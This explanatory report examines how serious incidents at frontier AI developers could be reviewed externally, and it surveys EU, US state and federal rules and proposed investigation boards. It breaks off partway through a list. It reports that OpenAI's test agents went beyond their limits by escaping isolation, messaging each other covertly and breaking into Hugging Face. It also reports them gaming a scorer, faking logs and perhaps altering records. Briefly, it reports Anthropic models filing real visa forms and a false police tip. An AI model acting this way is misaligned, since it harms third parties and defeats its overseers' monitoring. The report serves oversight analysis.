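# Binding external review of serious incidents at frontier AI developers: jurisdiction, participation and caseload

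## What is binding external review of an AI incident?

Binding external review of an AI incident is an investigation by a body outside the AI company that ends in a decision the company is legally required to obey. Such a body would establish what went wrong, decide what caused it or who was at fault, and order changes. No institution appears to hold all of these powers over AI companies at the end of 2026. Accident investigators in other industries and the regional human-rights courts hold some of them in their own fields, so a design could draw on both.

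Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold, by computing power or revenue. A serious incident is any event at or through such a company that caused grave harm or showed a risk of it. Statutes use their own, narrower terms.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The models ran as agents, so each could issue commands on a computer and keep working on its task, in some cases for days. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without some of the safeguards that its public products carry. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the agents found a way to leave messages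 for one another in a piece of shared software and then got onto the internet. There they collected login credentials that users of other services had left exposed. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said that no person directed any of this.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, the company described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents and said it did not know which model powered them. It had called in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer checking whether the breach had affected its own data. After an internal alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own agents on July 20, a week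 after it had ended, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21.

OpenAI conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared software. OpenAI took that software offline, fixed the vulnerabilities it had found, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

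OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of the message board, and let them talk to nine of its researchers. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

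This was generous access by the standards of a private company, but it had large gaps. The investigators could not run the main model, an internal research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each further dataset. The transcripts were so long that they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that Sol had misled them, or that some agents had successfully altered the records, particularly after July 13, when the agents penetrated more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

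OpenAI also set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six of them resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for any such investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement put a good deal out of bounds:

- whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents;
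- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were any good.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they flagged it.

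Even so, the outside reviewers changed the explanation of why the models broke into Hugging Face. In its preliminary statement of July 21, OpenAI had written that the purpose was to obtain the test solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. The agents' recorded reasoning mostly indicated that they broke in to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating.

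### Five functions, and who performed them

A complete review has five functions: reporting the incident, investigating it with access to the records and the people involved, deciding on cause or fault, ordering a remedy, and publishing reasons that guide the next case. A finding of cause explains how the incident happened, while a finding of fault assigns responsibility for it. After the Hugging Face incident, these functions were handled as follows.

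| Function | Who performed it | With what force |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Statements to the public; notices to some authorities |
| Investigating | Hugging Face; OpenAI, with the security company CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood on seven questions | METR and Redwood worked by invitation |
| Finding cause or fault | OpenAI on cause; METR and Redwood on the agents' reasoning | Nobody with legal authority had ruled on fault by mid-November |
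| Ordering a remedy | Nobody | OpenAI chose its own remedies |
| Publishing reasons for later cases | OpenAI, METR and Redwood published findings | No later investigator has to follow them |

OpenAI was fairly forthcoming about the cause. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it named four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking (earning a good score by a route the trainers never intended), persistence at tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency of agents to adopt goals from one another. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to this emphasis on model behaviour. They argue that an inquiry into model behaviour risks building the company's defence for it if the inquiry leaves out the design of the test environment and the decisions of management.

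The events of June 27 support the objection. Someone decided to let the run continue. METR and Redwood did not examine that decision because they had agreed to study agent behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing its processes for responding to such events. Outside readers can therefore learn very little about why the people in charge let the run continue, although they can learn a great deal about what the agents wrote to each other.

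The remedies were substantial. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, restricted internet access from its research systems, and promised much closer monitoring of agents' reasoning. But OpenAI chose these measures itself and named its own Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group to review them. If it dropped one of these measures next year, the METR and Redwood investigation would give nobody a right to object.

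The fifth function is setting precedent. Wijk and colleagues called their exercise an "excellent precedent," meaning an example worth copying. In the stricter legal sense, a precedent is an earlier reasoned decision that later decisions follow or must explain departing from. The July investigation produced a useful method and useful facts, but no rule about what a developer must do when its agents leave notes for each other.

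### Audits, investigations, enforcement and judgments

Much of the discussion of AI oversight runs together four kinds of proceeding that start differently and end differently.

An audit is a scheduled check of a developer's practices and does not require an incident. The nearest example is from November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to internal models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The arrangement has limits much like those of July. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

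An incident investigation starts from an event and works backwards to its causes. The METR and Redwood inquiry is an example, despite its limits. It produced findings. Such investigators may also make recommendations, which the recipient may lawfully reject even where it has to reply to them.

In an enforcement action, a regulator uses its statutory powers to demand information and, if it finds a violation, to seek penalties or changes. The inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, could become an enforcement action, but it was still an inquiry when Nguyen and colleagues wrote about it in early November. A regulator asks whether somebody broke a particular rule, so it may have little reason to explain an accident in which nobody broke one.

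A court's judgment settles a claim that one party has brought against another, and the losing party must comply. No court has yet issued a judgment on the Hugging Face incident. A judgment would most likely come from the suit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on November 16. The state wants the court to order changes in how the company tests its models.

A binding decision is one that its addressee has a legal duty to carry out and that can be enforced. A court judgment is the clearest example. The review body would explain the incident, as an investigator does, and issue binding decisions, as a court does. One institution may not be able to do both well, because people tend to talk more freely to someone who cannot punish them.

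### The case for and against

The argument for outside review starts with conflict of interest. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI, the company under examination, chose the investigators, the dates, most of the access and the final cuts to the text. Even without bad faith, a company has commercial reasons to prefer some questions to others, and the questions left out in July were the ones most likely to embarrass management. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own 37-page report also left out the prompt it had given the agents. METR and Redwood could partly fill that gap because the prompt was among their seven questions. It had told agents to use only one specified flaw in the target software.

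The other half of the argument concerns lessons that stay inside one company. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are the easiest to keep quiet. In July, for example, agents planted a doctored file in a store of trusted software from which other OpenAI systems could have fetched and run it, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A competitor with the same weakness would have learned of it only because OpenAI chose to publish the incident. Companies may often choose not to publish. California's complaint, as SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* relays it from NBC News, alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made 27 of them public. No court has tested that allegation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation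 GovAI, reaches a similar concern through a different argument and recommends mandatory independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

The first objection to binding review is that many officials are already involved. Nguyen and colleagues list seven American inquiries into the incident, one by a Senate subcommittee, one by the FTC, one by a coalition of state attorneys general, and four by individual states. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Senate inquiry alone came with sixteen questions and a deadline of October 1. An eighth inquiry would take up engineers' time while they are trying to repair the damage. The objection is fair, but it is a stronger argument against adding a body than against replacing several overlapping inquiries with one good one. It also assumes that the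 existing inquiries will together produce a public account of causes, which is not the main job of any of them.

Trade secrets are harder to handle. The private version of the METR and Redwood report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version and also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators had read the unredacted transcripts, so confidential access was workable, and the difficulty was over what to publish. This difficulty would be worse for a body with binding powers, because its decisions can guide later cases only if other developers can see the evidence behind them, and the most instructive evidence may be what a developer wants to keep from its competitors.

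The most serious objection is that legal consequences would make companies slower and less candid. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role one day after its staff made the connection, and METR and Redwood later revised that early statement's account of the agents' purpose. A company that expected a tribunal to treat its first statement as evidence would have good reason to wait until it was sure. Wijk and colleagues felt a related pressure as investigators. They wrote in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their substantive conclusions.

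That footnote is some of the best evidence for either camp. It shows that candour is fragile and that investigators who depend on an invitation are under some pressure to protect the next one. A legal right of entry would remove that pressure, but it would not make a developer notice an incident or keep the logs. For a week in July, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, so it had nothing to report.

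### Three questions that depend on each other

Even if one accepts the argument for it, such a body would first need jurisdiction, the legal power to decide a case. Jurisdiction is always limited to certain persons, subjects, places and periods. How would the body get that power over a frontier developer? Could the developer or its home state (the country whose law governs its main operations) refuse to take part or withdraw later? Would the body hear enough cases to build consistent precedent?

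A review body's caseload depends on its jurisdiction and on who participates. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the main model was an internal prototype, and Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover it. GovAI notes that California officials said the incident fell short of the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A review body with similar limits might never have examined one of the year's most closely studied AI incidents.

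A review body also hears fewer serious incidents when developers can easily leave, and this loss compounds the loss from limited jurisdiction. As a hypothetical example, if the body's rules cover half of all serious incidents, and half of those happen at developers that have since left, it hears a quarter of the total. The developers that leave may also have the most to hide, in which case the incidents the body hears would be a poor sample of all serious incidents.

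However, wider jurisdiction and firmer orders also give developers and governments more reason to stay out, if they are allowed to. A body that fears departures may soften its decisions, much as Wijk and colleagues weighed the effect of their report on future invitations. And while cases are few, nobody can predict how the body will rule, which gives a cautious company another reason to stay out.

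## Who can compel a developer to answer for an incident today?

Several authorities can already compel a frontier developer to answer for a serious incident, but none can compel a full answer. The European Commission has the widest powers. California can fine a developer that fails to report a narrow class of incidents, and New York will be able to do so from January 2027. The FTC and Congress can demand evidence, but no statute backs the White House's new demand for immediate disclosure. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide how, when and what to report. That is true of most of the incidents of 2026, but it understates what a determined regulator could do under European law.

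### Europe's duty to report

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties for model makers on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, these duties bind any frontier company that has used at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model deployed in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, can exempt a company by granting a waiver.

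Article 55 requires these providers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Article gives no deadline in days, but Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, which lays out one way of complying with the Act, sets specific ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

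The reports must include a root-cause analysis, the chain of events, and the corrective measures the company has taken or recommends. A regulator could learn a lot from an honest report this detailed, but the developer writes it, so the Commission begins with the company's own account of its actions.

Providers and regulators can also disagree about which incidents are serious. The Act's definition lists death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not name hacking, although the Code gives serious cybersecurity breaches their own deadline. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how grave an incident must be. It gives the example of the RubyGems incident, named after the package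 registry for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

OpenAI filed a serious incident report on the Hugging Face incident, and commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required it to. In September, Hennis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required the report. In October, Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

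### Models that stay inside the company

The doubt is greatest for a model the developer has never released. As Kodama and Chen note, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market." Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research prototype, so a developer in OpenAI's position could argue that the duty to report never applied to that model.

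The Commission would have some answers. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, conditionally exempts models used purely for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, though a recital cannot override an article. The Commission's guidelines also refer to supervising a model throughout its "entire model lifecycle." This helps the Commission if a prototype later becomes a product, because its training and testing are then part of the product's history, but much less if the company abandons the prototype. If GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was already on the European market in July, its involvement might also have been enough to trigger the duty.

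So the Commission's claim is strongest over a model on the market or headed for it, and weakest over a research model the developer never means to sell. No EU court appears to have ruled on this. GovAI recommends ending the uncertainty by extending reporting rules to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

### What the Commission can do next

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. They escalate.

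The European Commission can require documents and other information from a provider under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Regulators can also interview employees during an investigation, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

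If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts to do this and may demand access to the model, including its source code. If the Act covered the model, such an expert would be in a much stronger position than METR and Redwood were at OpenAI.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider take steps to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can be fined under Article 101. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover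 of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The company can challenge such a decision before the EU courts, which can annul it if it is unlawful and can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. Of the systems discussed here, only the European one allows a specialist AI regulator to issue a binding decision that a court can then review. However, the courts review the Commission's decisions, so if it examines an incident and makes no decision, they may have no case to hear.

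The remedies also fit products better than experiments. Withdrawing a model from the market is a severe sanction when the model has millions of users, but it does nothing about an unreleased prototype that is dangerous because of how the company tests it.

People outside the Commission have few ways to start the process. According to Help Net Security, the AI Act's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build on a provider's model can complain about the provider, and people with inside knowledge can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. The victim of an attack cannot file a formal complaint under the Act unless it builds on the attacker's model, so it mostly depends on the Commission to act on its own.

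The Commission has moved cautiously so far. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it before they disclosed their summer incidents publicly. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally." The EU announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office. On August 29 the office issued its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Mondaq reports that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

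*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission appears to have gone no further by early December, with no evaluation, ordered measure or fine over an incident on the public record. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the powers may yet prove effective. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year.

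### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Unlike the European duty, SB 53 does not depend on deployment, so it can cover an internal prototype. Stricter rules apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

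California therefore reaches models that Europe may miss, but it requires a report only after much graver events. Its four kinds of critical safety incident are:

- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident;
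- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold." Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his remark and a later statement from the office that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

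The first three categories are easy to rule out because nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth comes closer to applying. Mission Local notes that, according to METR, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. Mission Local's explanation is that SB 53 covers only incidents outside an evaluation, and the attack happened during one. That exception seems too broad, since Kodama and Chen describe one only for tests designed to elicit deceptive behaviour, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking. The officials may have concluded instead that the deception did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow gave no reason in the published remark, so other developers cannot tell how the state would treat a similar case.

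The gap is partly deliberate. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers narrowed SB 53's duty to report hacking to cases involving physical harm, and that technology industry lobbying weakened the law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits.

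OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 to go further. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a statement in which the company asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack quite well, but a duty to monitor for such conduct is weaker than a duty to report it.

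SB 53 lets the emergency office receive incident reports but does not empower it to search a company's systems or order a repair. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In the statutory text that Kodama and Chen reproduce, this penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

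Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. This requirement may matter more than the incident categories, because a company can break its own framework without anyone getting hurt. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

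The attorney general can also use powers outside SB 53. If his November suit against OpenAI succeeds, California will get a binding decision, but through ordinary litigation and many months after the event.

The public sees little of the reporting system. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, according to the bill's digest, which the law firm Sidley reproduces. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the emergency office instead writes an annual report to the governor and legislature that combines the incidents and removes names. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

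Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It acknowledges that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### New York and Illinois

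New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, and requires more detailed safety frameworks. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said it would allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and would create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, and Ziosi names New York and Illinois as states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired.

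If New York's incident categories follow California's closely, an attack like the one on Hugging Face may not trigger the 72-hour deadline. A shorter deadline also doesn't speed up detection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed in late September, and it told the police in early October.

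### Washington

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, although bills are pending in Congress. Federal officials therefore have to rely on general powers or persuasion.

Federal law bars unfair or deceptive business practices and allows the FTC to issue civil investigative demands for documents and testimony, which courts can enforce. A proven violation or a settlement can lead to an order that binds the company for years. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, but it can seek penalties from one that breaks an order. The FTC has no rule requiring developers to report incidents to it. Its investigations are normally confidential, so other developers may learn nothing from one that ends without a case.

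Congressional letters are weaker because they create no legal duty to answer, even when they set a deadline. Members have asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail," according to Mission Local. A committee can issue a subpoena, and a company that defies one risks contempt proceedings. But a subpoena only obtains evidence, and the committee could not then order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests.

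The White House has used the strongest language. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on October 4. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. According to Hoefer, the model should have filled out a practice copy of the form but used the real one when the copy failed to load. None of the applications was processed, and Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government.

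The task force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm, calling this a mandatory national-security obligation. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the statement named no penalties, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that there was no information on how anyone would monitor compliance. A White House statement cannot create a legal duty without a supporting statute, and the task force cited none in the published accounts.

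The process is still being set up. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build the system through which developers warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The White House says the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

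On October 16, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their new term, "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence), as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An event can qualify even if it harms no one outside the developer. The agencies also define near misses and recommend tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis, and stronger controls before a system restarts.

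This definition would cover both the visa applications and the Hugging Face attack, neither of which fits easily under SB 53. It is the broadest American definition of an AI incident, but no developer has to follow the document that contains it. The document could still gain some legal force, because SB 53 allows California's emergency office to accept a suitable federal reporting standard in place of its own.

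The White House accord of September 29 has the same weakness. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the commitments as voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding." CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies agreed on December 3 that each company would hire an external auditor by December 31 and aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by January 31, 2027. The audits cover a company's practices, and the published terms do not require an investigation after an incident.

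The task force may want more authority. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said in October that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work." MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he suggested auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The FTC's chairman is also one of the task force's leaders, so a developer that ignores the task force's demands might attract the FTC's attention. That gives developers a reason to cooperate, but any power to compel them would come from the FTC's own statute.

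### Does this already amount to binding review?

On paper, the European Commission has most of the powers a binding review body would need, which supports the view that a new body is unnecessary. It can compel information, send in experts, require changes and impose large fines, and its decisions can be challenged in court. The better argument for adding to the existing system is that nearly all of these powers are optional.

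GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent external investigation of an incident. The developer investigates itself and submits the result. The Commission may then ask questions or appoint experts to evaluate the model, but it does not have to. No other regime covered here requires an independent investigation of each serious incident either. After the Hugging Face attack, the closest thing to an independent investigation was the METR and Redwood inquiry, which OpenAI invited voluntarily.

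Some discretion is sensible, because a regulator that had to investigate every report in depth would soon run out of staff, and a few good investigations are more useful than many shallow ones. But the Commission has no general duty to explain publicly why it did not pursue an incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found the developer's account convincing, doubted its own jurisdiction, or was busy with something else. The EU rules also do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, as GovAI notes.

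The Commission and California can fine a developer only for breaking a rule. If a developer followed its framework and reported on time but still lost control of its agents, California could not fine it. The Commission could still act if it found a systemic risk in the model, but its powers would be less suited to an incident caused by a badly designed test or a poor decision by on-call staff.

The existing regimes compare as follows.

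| Regime | Who it covers | Duty to report, and deadline | Can officials demand evidence? | Can they order a change? | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; internal models uncertain | Serious incidents; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes, and they can evaluate the model | Yes, subject to the EU courts | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No general duty to publish incident reports |
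| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including internal models | Four categories; 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | The attorney general can investigate; the emergency office mainly receives reports | Only through a court | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Annual summary without names |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California; 72 hours | The attorney general can investigate | Only through a court | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Annual report from the new oversight office |
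| FTC | Most companies doing business in the US | None specific to AI incidents | Yes | Yes, after a proven violation or a settlement | Usually none for a first violation; penalties for breaking an order | Complaints and final orders |
| Congress | Companies within a committee's remit | None | By subpoena; a letter has no legal force | No | Contempt proceedings for defying a subpoena | Whatever the committee releases |
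| Super Intelligence Force | Developers of advanced models | "Immediate" disclosure, without a legal duty | No power of its own | No power of its own | None named | Not yet settled |

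## What new review bodies have been proposed?

None of the proposals public by early December 2026 would create a single body that investigates serious AI incidents, issues binding orders and publishes its reasons. Two bills in Congress would set up boards that could investigate incidents but not issue orders. Other proposals would let a federal department halt a dangerous model without requiring anyone to determine how an incident happened. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to covering all three functions, but it divides them among different people and sets a very high threshold for issuing an order.

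### Boards that investigate

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. The bill would create a five-member federal board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. ExecutiveGov, a site that covers federal agencies, reports that the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. The board would have no regulatory power, so a developer could lawfully reject every recommendation.

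Even so, Markey's proposed board would be a big improvement on the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood worked from an agreed list of questions, which left out the decisions of OpenAI's management. The board could examine technical and organisational causes, as well as failures by regulators. It could ask who let the ExploitGym run continue on June 27 and subpoena OpenAI's records of that decision.

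The weak point is the trigger, which must be a major cybersecurity incident. ExecutiveGov describes incidents in federal civilian systems and in other systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. SC Media mentions only federal systems and critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so the July attack fits ExecutiveGov's wider description much better. Some incidents of 2026 were not attacks. An AI model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, would hardly count as a cybersecurity incident, although it is useful evidence about the developer's controls.

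The board would also study near misses and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting them. That system should help companies that already want to share what went wrong, but it would do little to get reports from companies that don't.

A second proposed board comes from the House, where Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 18. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The board would identify the root causes of incidents and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. It would have no enforcement power, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov's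 *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that a majority of the board would have to approve each investigation, under published selection criteria.

This board would be less independent than Markey's because, like the former Cyber Safety Review Board, it would belong to the Department of Homeland Security, which may have played a part in the events under review. Neither account mentions a subpoena power, though Infosecurity Magazine says the bill has rules on access to information. Without that power, the board would depend on cooperation, as METR and Redwood did.

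The main argument for both boards is that developers have a conflict of interest when they investigate themselves. Critics make the same complaint about the present system, SC Media reports. The boards' lack of sanctions should help keep witnesses candid, as it does for transport-accident investigators. The obvious objection is that a developer under commercial pressure may not act on even a good report.

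Two other proposals are less developed. A July draft from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) would have the Commerce Department establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with some members chosen by CISA and the federal standards institute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen. A caucus is an informal group, so it can question companies but cannot compel them to answer.

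### What developers would report under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules and receive incident reports.

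A developer's duties would grow with its size:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It must report incidents.
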